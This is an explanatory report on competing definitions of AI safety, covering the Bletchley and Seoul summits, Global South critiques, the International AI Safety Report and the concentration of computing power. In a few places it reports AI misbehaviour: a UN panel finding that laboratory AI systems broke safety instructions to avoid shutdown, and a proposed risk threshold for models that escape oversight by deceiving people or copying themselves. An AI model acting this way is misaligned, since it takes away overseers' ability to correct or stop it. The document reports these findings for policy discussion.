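# Who defines AI safety: global AI summits, wealthy nations and local safety standards

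## What "AI safety" can mean and why the choice matters

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. For years it was mainly the concern of researchers and a few companies. Governments took it up in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. Since then they have argued over which harms the term covers, at further summits and at the United Nations, most recently in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026. The Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Many governments in the Global South (roughly, the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) object that this focus leaves out the harms their own people already face.

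Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya, a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training or testing a model. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) found that when Google Translate was given English medical sentences, it consistently turned "antibiotics" into the Tigrinya for insecticide. According to the translation of one hospital discharge note, the patient had received insecticide through a drip and would now go home with more to take by mouth.

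The researchers used 500 sentences for Tigrinya and 500 for Amharic, half of them from World Health Organization health pages and half from the discharge summaries of a Boston hospital. Native speakers graded each translation for clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the grades. In the hospital half, over 17% of the mistranslations carried a high clinical risk in each language. (The researchers chose sentences to get a wide spread of errors, so this is not the rate a patient would meet in ordinary use.)

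Google Translate is not a frontier model, but a frontier model could make the same mistake. The tests that governments have set up since 2023 mostly check whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its testers. A model could pass all of them and still give a patient instructions to swallow insecticide, because nobody had tested it in Tigrinya. Whether that model counts as safe depends on the definition of "safe", and at least three are in use.

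### Three meanings in use

The first meaning is preventing catastrophe from highly capable models. Such a model might give a novice the skill to make a biological weapon, or act against its instructions without anyone being able to stop it. *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure* (Sengupta, 2026), a briefing for two organisations that promote wider participation in AI policy, describes this as a concern with unlikely events of very high impact. It connects the concern with the researchers, technology figures and philanthropists who have called for a pause in AI development. Most AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, also largely use this meaning.

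There is now laboratory evidence for these risks, which critics often call speculative. Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, called them speculative in *A new writing series* (February 2025) and argued that talk of existential danger had crowded out harms already under way. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts from every region of the world, found that AI systems in laboratories had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems did not exist. It also covers the Tigrinya mistranslations, and does not treat present harms and loss of control as rival subjects.

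In its second meaning, AI safety is the prevention of any serious harm from AI, including discrimination and exclusion. Sengupta finds this usage among civil society organisations, digital rights advocates and Global South governments. The harms include biased decisions, loss of privacy, badly paid and precarious work, and having no way to get a wrong decision reversed. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by researchers and practitioners from Africa, adopts a version that covers threats to "both humanity and the environment". One of its examples is the facial recognition cameras that Ugandan police claimed to have used to track down more than 836 suspects, in a country where activists distrust the government's record on human rights. The second meaning mostly includes the first and adds many other harms. The white paper, for example,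 still lists existential risk, and it takes its categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, an expert review that grew out of the summits.

The third meaning is the protection of national security, and Britain is the clearest example. According to eWeek, the British AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 to explore all the risks, including social harms. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed the risks the new name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He also told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

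People disagree about how much changed beyond the name. Kyle maintained that the new name described what the team had always done. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the opposite view from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society. The United States also renamed its institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with neither "safety" nor "security" in the title.

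These meanings overlap more than the disputes over them suggest. Kyle's list includes weapons and cyberattacks, which also concern people worried about catastrophe, as well as fraud and child abuse, which would count as serious harms under the broad meaning. But the security meaning leaves out discrimination and exclusion, which the broad meaning was supposed to bring in.

"Security" also has more than one meaning. Segun and colleagues use "AI security" mainly for protecting models and data from attackers, a much narrower sense than Kyle's. In some languages, it is hard to distinguish safety from security. At the webinar recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety". The usual word, *seguridad*, means both safety and security.

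### Model risk and deployment risk

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) sorts the harms more usefully, into model risk and deployment risk. Liz Orembo, of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa, also sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack or acting against instructions. Deployment risk arises when someone uses a system in a particular place. Orembo's examples of deployment risk are a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot really refuse, a welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translation system that fails in a language nobody tested.

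A safety result from one setting may therefore not hold in another. An institute in one country can test a model honestly, find nothing wrong and publish the result. A clinic or bank elsewhere may then use the same model with people who speak another language and have different legal protections, and it may cause harm in a setting the institute did not test.

Orembo's second claim is that most proposals for AI safety rules assume a country with working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. They also assume reliable electricity and jobs that leave written records. For example, a rule might require companies to publish a transparency report. In a country with those institutions, a journalist can spot a problem in the report, a regulator can open an inquiry, and a court can order compensation. Without them, a company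 can comply with the rule and publish the report without making anyone safer.

Orembo argues for this but gives no count of cases in which an imported rule failed. Evidence about what makes AI beneficial offers some support. The United Nations panel describes a programme in India that used AI to help screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness. The programme saved the sight of thousands, in combination with an existing care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment. If a system's benefits depend that heavily on the institutions around it, its harms probably do too.

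The two kinds of risk overlap, though. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the Brookings webinar about the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people already work as operators. Cheap voice cloning and automated phishing would make those operations more effective. This is a model risk because it comes from what the models can do, but the amount of harm depends on local policing and on how well people's banks protect them. Safeguards are another mixed case, since some work in English but fail in other languages. Orembo calls the worries about frontier models legitimate, but objects that governments measure one kind of risk with growing care and hardly measure the other.

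### What a definition decides

The definitions of AI safety in summit declarations matter because much practical work follows from them, starting with safety tests.

An institute has limited staff and must specify what it will look for. Britain's looks for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's has given priority to testing in several languages, and India's is meant to promote research on Indian data, in keeping with the country's social and linguistic diversity, as Sengupta reports. The definition of safety also determines whether an institute should test a model alone or as deployed. If the worry is that a model knows how to make a pathogen, it makes sense to test the model by itself, since that knowledge is dangerous wherever the model is used. If the worry is a wrongful refusal of credit, testing the model alone reveals very little. The UN panel insists that evaluators must examine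 the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. Companies often set the working definition of safety. The panel found that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

Research funding tends to follow what the tests measure. When Britain renamed its institute, it also announced a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, its interior ministry. Asked about bias, Kyle said the department dealt with it elsewhere and cited a government programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That answer is reasonable in a country that can spread the work across several agencies and budgets, but it is much less help to a country that has none of them and depends on what better-funded institutes produce. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains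 AI safety researchers in Africa, told the Brookings webinar that the continent lacked funding for AI safety in general, as well as the computing power and reliable electricity that the research needs.

The definition of AI safety also affects which failures are recorded, because any incident-reporting system needs a definition to set its threshold. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents, which include certain breaches of fundamental rights as well as deaths and damage to health. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also maintain incident databases. A scheme that collected only cases of models evading their controls would leave out the insecticide note, and the patient might never learn that the translation was wrong.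 Someone consulting the records a few years later would find no problems with Tigrinya and could easily conclude that there hadn't been any.

The definition of safety also determines who counts as an expert. If safety means preventing catastrophe, the experts are machine learning researchers and specialists in weapons and computer security. Under the broad meaning, a Tigrinya-speaking physician and a lawyer who handles welfare appeals count as experts. Orembo would add the civil society groups that work directly with affected communities, because they often encounter these harms long before anyone formally reports them. The technical and security experts are far easier to find in rich countries. According to Okolo, African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences.

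Choosing different experts seems to change which risks count as AI safety. The UN panel is co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and its findings range from loss of control over AI agents to mistranslated prescriptions. Its mandate was also broader than a safety institute's, so the choice of experts can't fully explain that range. Experts go on to advise governments on what to test next, and by then the definition is hard to change, even if nobody intended that.

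There is still a decent case for the narrow definition. Few people can judge whether a model would help build a biological weapon, and an institute that also had to rule on every unfair loan would probably do both jobs badly. A catastrophe would also cross borders, and no court could reverse it. The main disagreement is about who will deal with the other harms. Someone who believes other authorities will do so can accept the narrow definition without much worry, but Orembo argues that in many countries no such authority exists or has the means to act.

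### What governments had agreed before 2023

Governments had agreed on principles for AI before the Bletchley summit. In 2019 the OECD, which then had 36 members, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, covering inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, robustness and accountability. Safety appears under robustness, as one item in a longer list. The G20, a group of large economies that includes Brazil, India and South Africa, endorsed principles based on the OECD's in the same year.

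Two years later UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. All 193 of its member states at the time agreed to it, more than five times the membership of the OECD. Its principles are based on human rights and dignity and include fairness, transparency and human oversight. It also covers policy on data, the environment, gender equality, education and health. The Recommendation already included most of what Global South governments now say is missing from AI safety.

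By the end of 2021, something close to the broad meaning had near-universal formal support. But neither text was binding, and neither set out tests that a model had to pass. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was also not a member of UNESCO when the vote took place. It had left at the end of 2018 and rejoined in 2023.

### The Global South and small states

"Global South" is a loose term based more on income and history than on geography. Some writers prefer "Global Majority", since most of the world's people live in these countries. Okolo uses that name for people in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Oceania, the Middle East and most of Asia outside East Asia. This includes some wealthy countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, which trains its own large models. China calls itself a developing country, but companies there and in the United States develop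 almost all the leading general-purpose models, so in this dispute it belongs with the countries that make the models. Okolo also points out that disadvantaged groups inside rich countries suffer many of the same harms, for instance in health care and employment.

A small state is a country with a small population and little bargaining power on its own. It need not be poor. Singapore, which has a safety institute and many AI policies, is a small state, and so is Tuvalu, which is trying to preserve its culture in case rising seas submerge its territory. AI companies don't have to change their products to keep either country's business.

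Neither group votes or thinks as a bloc. The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Desmarais (2026) reports that Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The speakers at the Brookings webinar, who came from or worked on five regions, also disagreed about what AI safety was. Kraprayoon, speaking on Southeast Asia, wanted more work on the cyber capabilities of frontier models. Chege defined the field as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a definition for the Caribbean wide enough to include control over local data and the absence of Creole and Indigenous languages from training material. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori graduate student in Australia, rejected the whole enterprise as a "technological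 theology" that ignored data centres' existing use of water and power.

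## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the first summits, 2023 and 2024

### How Britain chose the subject and the guests

Britain planned the first AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), acknowledges that AI safety has no universally agreed definition. It suggests a broad one, the prevention of physical, psychological or economic harm from AI, whether to one person or to the whole world. It then limits the summit to two risks, mainly from frontier models. One is misuse, where a model helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other is loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting as people intend.

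The government justified this by arguing that existing international processes and national policies could best deal with AI's other harms, which it accepted could include misinformation, discrimination and large-scale job automation. It named the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that supports applied research) and the Hiroshima AI Process of the G7, a group of rich democracies. Britain wanted a separate conversation about frontier models. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described these models in *What does the future of AI look like?* as the work of a small number of companies.

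The weak point of this argument is the membership of those other forums. The OECD consists mostly of rich countries, the Council of Europe is European, and the G7 has only seven members. The Global Partnership was more open, and India was about to chair it, but most African governments had no seat in any of the four. UNESCO, where 193 countries had agreed on AI ethics two years earlier, is not among the examples. So Britain was leaving the harms that most concerned Global South governments to bodies in which many of those governments had no say.

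Britain also wanted a small meeting. Clifford wrote that about 100 people would attend, partly because the venue was small and partly to keep the discussion focused, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The places would go in roughly equal shares to ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. In its introduction to the summit, the government said it sought a small number of countries and organisations that had "already done thinking in this area". This criterion favoured those that already had AI researchers and policies. Everyone else could put questions to the organisers on social media. Four official preparatory events, each with a British institution as partner, also contributed to the planning.

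About 150 people attended the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's guest list, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments besides Britain's, 46 academic and civil society bodies, and 40 companies and industry groups. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that half of those 40 were headquartered in the United States. Only two of the 46 academic and civil society bodies came from Africa or Latin America: the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the National University of Córdoba in Argentina.

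### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. Three were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), two were Latin American (Brazil and Chile), and three were Southeast Asian (Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore). India was the only country from South Asia, and no Caribbean or Pacific island state took part. Nine were European, and the rest were the United States, Canada, Australia, China, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024.

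*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) came out of a meeting about frontier AI, but it begins with AI in housing, employment, schools, health care and the courts. It then lists fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention, all of which the signatories called "critically important". Much of this fits the broad meaning of safety that campaigners argue for.

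The governments used stronger language about frontier AI, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were most worried about areas such as cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and said that understanding these risks better was "especially urgent".

The commitments differ even more than the adjectives do. On the broad range of risks, the governments resolved to cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which committed nobody to anything new. On frontier AI, their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies that included safety tests and public bodies able to run them, and support an international research network. On development, the signatories welcomed policies that could help poorer countries build AI capacity, but named no funding amount or funder.

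The next day, Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, and the participants backed a scientific report on frontier AI. A smaller group agreed on a plan for testing new models, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The group included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU, along with ten companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia took part in the testing plan, and neither did China, although it had signed the declaration.

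Under the plan, governments would take a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They would share the results with other countries where the model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". A country that only used such models could still act to protect its citizens, but it would depend on tests that others had designed, and the governments holding the results would decide whether to share them. The participants would also "look to support" testing capacity in developing countries.

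Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The funding was a much more substantial commitment to development than a statement of support in a declaration, but it did not bring African governments into the testing plan.

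The Chair's Summary also records a wider discussion than the outcomes suggest. Participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and they wanted governments to tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks. Some raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the technology to build AI but will still be affected by it. Others proposed that governments presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, or that testing cover deployment as well as development, because some risks depend on context. The proposal to test deployment is close to Orembo's distinction between model risk and deployment risk. The summary includes it in a list of more ambitious ideas for later summits, which ends with equity.

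### Seoul: who signed what

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online. Its official priorities were safety, innovation and inclusivity, whereas the first summit had only one. Leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from a larger group of countries adopted a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both texts.

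| Region | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Latin America | Brazil, Chile | Chile, Mexico | None |
| South Asia | India | India | None |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | Singapore |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | Japan, South Korea | Japan, South Korea |
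| Middle East and Türkiye | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | None |
| Europe | Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine; EU | Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine; EU | Britain, France, Germany, Italy; EU |
| United States and Canada | Both | Both | Both |
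| Oceania | Australia (New Zealand from October 2024) | Australia, New Zealand | Australia |

The leaders' declaration has the same signatories as the Bletchley testing plan: ten countries and the EU. By the second summit, they formed a settled inner group, all of them rich. The leaders also set out a shared ambition for an international network on the science of AI safety "among key partners", which led to later cooperation between safety institutes.

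Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the other text. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but did not sign this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China still took part in the summit and is one of the 20 governments on the UK government's participants list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Rwanda is the only African government on the list, and there are none from Latin America. Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria signed the ministers' statement but are not on the list, and the same is true of Israel, the Netherlands and New Zealand. They may have joined remotely or agreed to the text afterwards, so the number of signatures probably overstates how many Southern governments attended in person. The Seoul list also has fewer academic and civil society bodies, with nine compared to 46 at Bletchley.

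On paper, the ministers' statement gave the Global South more than Bletchley had. It covers "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from the deployment and use of current systems. The ministers recognised that testing methods need to consider cultural and linguistic diversity. This bears directly on failures like the Tigrinya mistranslations, and the Bletchley Declaration does not mention it. The ministers also promised to promote AI education and recognised a need for more joint research with developing countries. But they set no deadline for any of this, although they did set a target date for their work on severe risks from frontier models.

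### Company commitments and risk thresholds

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day in Seoul. Nine were American, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework. In rough outline, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold above which the risk from it would be "intolerable". It then tests its models and adds safeguards to keep the risk below that threshold. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold.

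Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the commitments were voluntary. The companies would set their own risk thresholds, with advice from trusted parties including "home governments as appropriate". For nine of the sixteen, that meant the US government. The announcement did not give the same role to governments of countries where people would only use the models. Nigeria's government, for instance, had no stated part in deciding how much risk was intolerable for Nigerians.

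The promise had an effect. Before Seoul, only three of the sixteen companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published detailed policies of this kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. By March 2025, at least ten of the sixteen, including Naver and G42, had a framework listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Within a year, most of the companies had written down what they considered too dangerous, which is quick for an international agreement.

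Ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to set thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. One candidate in the statement is a model that gives meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement gives no figure or test for either.

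The ministers included "deployment contexts" among the factors that might count in judging risk, but thresholds suit model risk much better than deployment risk. A tester can ask whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen and compare the answer with a fixed level. A credit-scoring system that turns away informal traders, however, has no dangerous capability to measure. The harm builds up from thousands of ordinary refusals and depends on whether the traders can appeal. Someone could still set a limit, such as a maximum error rate for each group of applicants, but it would have to apply to a particular system in a particular country.

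### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley has lasted longer than most of what the summits produced. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and now also co-chairs the United Nations panel. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, how it might cause harm and how to reduce the risks, but makes no policy recommendations.

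Governments take part through an advisory panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD. The July 2025 version of the UK government's list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, shows that countries nominated different kinds of people. India and Brazil chose university professors, Kenya chose an official from its technology ministry, Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony, and the United States chose a government lawyer.

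The panel has limited influence over the text. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), it meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. Bengio, the chair, decides the scope, chooses the writers and has the final say on wording. A member who disagrees can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the objection. On the UN's climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Because Bengio has the final say on the AI report, no government can weaken a finding it dislikes or insist on a subject he has left out.

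The 30 countries on the panel are the 28 that signed at Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand. When Britain decided whom to invite to a two-day meeting in 2023, it also decided which governments would advise on a leading scientific report about AI risk for years afterwards. Three of Africa's 54 countries are on the panel. The number of nominating countries fell to 29 for the second edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

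The people who lead the writing work mainly in rich countries. Bengio is at the University of Montreal. Stephen Clare, who works independently, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing of a November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report*). The writing group included researchers from Tübingen and Oxford. When the first edition appeared, the UK government (2025) said that the British institute would host the secretariat until governments agreed on a permanent home. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, so these few names do not describe the whole group.

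Given all this, the first edition was surprisingly broad. It sorted risks into three groups. Malicious use included fake content, the manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions included unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks, which arise from the spread of AI through society, were covered in chapters on jobs, the environment, privacy, copyright, the dominance of a few companies, and the gap in AI research between a few countries and the rest. Bletchley's two risks were now part of a much longer list that also included several of the Global South's complaints.

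The second edition kept the three groups but put less in them. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on a law firm's blog, notes the edition's emphasis on current capabilities and emerging risks. Bias, the environment and privacy no longer have their own chapters, and the systemic risks are now effects on jobs and human autonomy. There is a reasonable case for concentrating on what changes fastest, and the UN panel, which the General Assembly appointed in the same month, also covers present harms. Still, the second edition dropped the only chapter on the research gap that the early summits had produced.

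### Does a frontier focus serve the Global South?

Critics objected to the summit's scope before it began. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported calls to look beyond frontier AI after Britain published its plans in September 2023. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, a collection of views from a British defence research institute, Stephanie Hare complained that civil society was missing from the guest list. Hare wanted it to include labour unions, human rights groups, children's rights organisations and people who knew about discrimination in areas such as policing and health care. The final list had no labour union, but it did include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, all of which work on present harms. Despite their presence, the summit's outcomes concentrated on frontier AI.

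Others objected to how few countries had a voice. On the day the summit opened, Okolo (2023), in *AI in the Global South*, set out different priorities, including internet access, electricity, local researchers and digital skills. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy institute, warned that leaving out most of the world's perspectives would allow AI to entrench global inequality. The youth organisation Encode Justice (2025) added the practical argument that companies can exploit the gaps if rules cover only some countries. This is plausible for many AI products but less convincing for training frontier models, because few countries have the chips and expertise to do it.

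Defenders of the summit had two main replies. The first was that a small group can agree faster, and the record partly supports this. Britain opened formal talks in early September 2023, and by 1 November it had a text that both the United States and China accepted. UNESCO's Recommendation had the support of almost every government but contained no tests for a model to pass. The second reply was that Bletchley was less exclusive than it might have been. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the countries came from every region and income group.

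But the testing plan was the agreement that most needed speed, and a smaller group settled it among themselves while the other countries were also at the summit. The declaration that all 28 countries signed imposed no binding duties, so a few more African or Caribbean signatures probably would not have delayed it for long.

The other reply was that catastrophic risks cross borders. An engineered pathogen would spread to countries that had missed the summit, and those with weak health systems would probably suffer most. If testing in London or Washington prevents such an attack, people in Malawi benefit even though their government had no part in the testing. That is a good reason to run the tests but not to leave countries out, since people who share a danger usually expect some say in how much of it is acceptable.

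Some researchers from the Global South have argued for paying attention to frontier AI. A month after Bletchley, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) examined how Southern countries could influence the governance of catastrophic AI risk in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* A year later, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) made a broader case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for a Canadian research centre. The paper concerns AI that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and they expected such AI within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, where Grace Chege also works.

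They argue that such systems would make existing weaknesses worse. Many Southern economies compete on cheap labour. If AI can do the work of a telemarketing or IT firm, Northern companies may bring that work home and automate it, and better robots could later let them do the same with factory work. Even where local expertise is lacking, armed groups could obtain AI weapons from foreign backers, much as outside powers have allegedly supplied drones to the warring sides in Sudan. Governments with a history of repression could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock in countries where courts are weak and data protection laws are missing or poorly enforced.

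The paper also predicts that manipulation will be easier where people trust AI, and cites a survey in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted it more than people in rich countries did. It warns that models trained mostly on Western data could push other cultures aside. The sixth risk it lists is that a system pursuing the wrong goals could cause mass death, which it argues would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it.

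The evidence for these six is uneven, and much of it consists of forecasts. The argument that less education makes people easier to manipulate relies on studies of belief in misinformation rather than manipulation itself. The claims about jobs and surveillance are better supported, because companies already send this kind of work to the Global South and governments there already use AI to monitor opponents.

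The paper also explains why these countries could not wait until AI arrived to regulate it. People could get around a ban with a virtual private network, which hides where a user is, and the data centres running the model might be abroad. The authors knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated how anyone was using AI. They conclude that the time to influence these systems is while companies are still developing them.

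This is a good argument against the view that frontier AI concerns only rich countries. It is a much weaker defence of the agenda set at Bletchley, because only two of the six risks, weapons and loss of control, fit that agenda closely. A model could pass every test for those two and still put telemarketers in Manila out of work. Progress on loss of control could even make AI more useful to a repressive government, unless someone also limits what that government may do with it. Abungu and colleagues point out that an autocrat might prefer AI to human enforcers, because a system under firm control is less likely to refuse an order out of conscience.

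The paper recommends that governments in the Global South set up expert groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into their national policies, and form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had by then signed texts at both summits, but the plan for testing the companies' models was still the one that ten countries and the EU had agreed without the three countries.

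## Computing power, data and the safety institutes since 2023

All the governments in the Bletchley testing plan were rich, and a common explanation is that they had the resources. On this account, compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI needs) and large stores of data allow companies in a few countries to build frontier models. The companies show new models to some governments before release. Those governments' safety institutes design the tests, and expert reports, summits and standards bodies then rely on the results. After a few years, according to this explanation, "AI safety" has come to mean whatever the institutes test.

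In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Chinasa Okolo and the Nigerian lawyer Mubarak Raji describe a similar cycle, in which economic power and power over the rules reinforce each other. They write that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards that other countries end up following.

### Who has the computing power

In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's "top 500 AI supercomputers". China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. An AI supercomputer is a large collection of AI chips, housed on one site, that can train big models.

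The panel took these figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The researchers searched company announcements and existing lists for systems that started up with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They found about 500 that had started up between 2019 and early 2025, so the "Top 500" is not a ranking of the largest machines. They calculated each country's share from the combined theoretical top speeds of 470 systems, including some older ones. In March 2025, the American systems were equivalent to about 850,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the Chinese systems to 110,000 and those in the European Union to 50,000.

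The researchers estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Adding one more large system could noticeably change the shares, but the researchers trust the national figures because they could check them against other data.

China's share is the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, advises treating the dataset's figures for China as lower bounds. The research group Epoch AI maintains the dataset. One complication is smuggled chips, which probably made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

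Still, Epoch AI reached a similar result for the United States using a different method. In October 2026, it estimated from customs records where AI compute had ended up since 2022.

| Measure | United States | China | Other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Epoch AI |
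| Notable AI models produced in 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations |

China produced about a third of the notable models with a much smaller share of the compute. Counting models gives a modest one the same weight as the largest, so the count probably overstates China's output somewhat. Even so, the number of models a country produces is not strictly proportional to its compute.

The 75% figure also does not show who uses or owns the compute. A hospital in Lagos can rent time on chips in Texas, and a data centre may belong to a company from another country. Pilz and colleagues found that private companies' share of the total rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The US government has legal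 authority over these companies but does not own their machines.

### Countries without data centres, and languages without data

Only 32 countries host data centres with the computing power for advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to an Oxford analysis cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Africa and South America have almost no such centres. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work.

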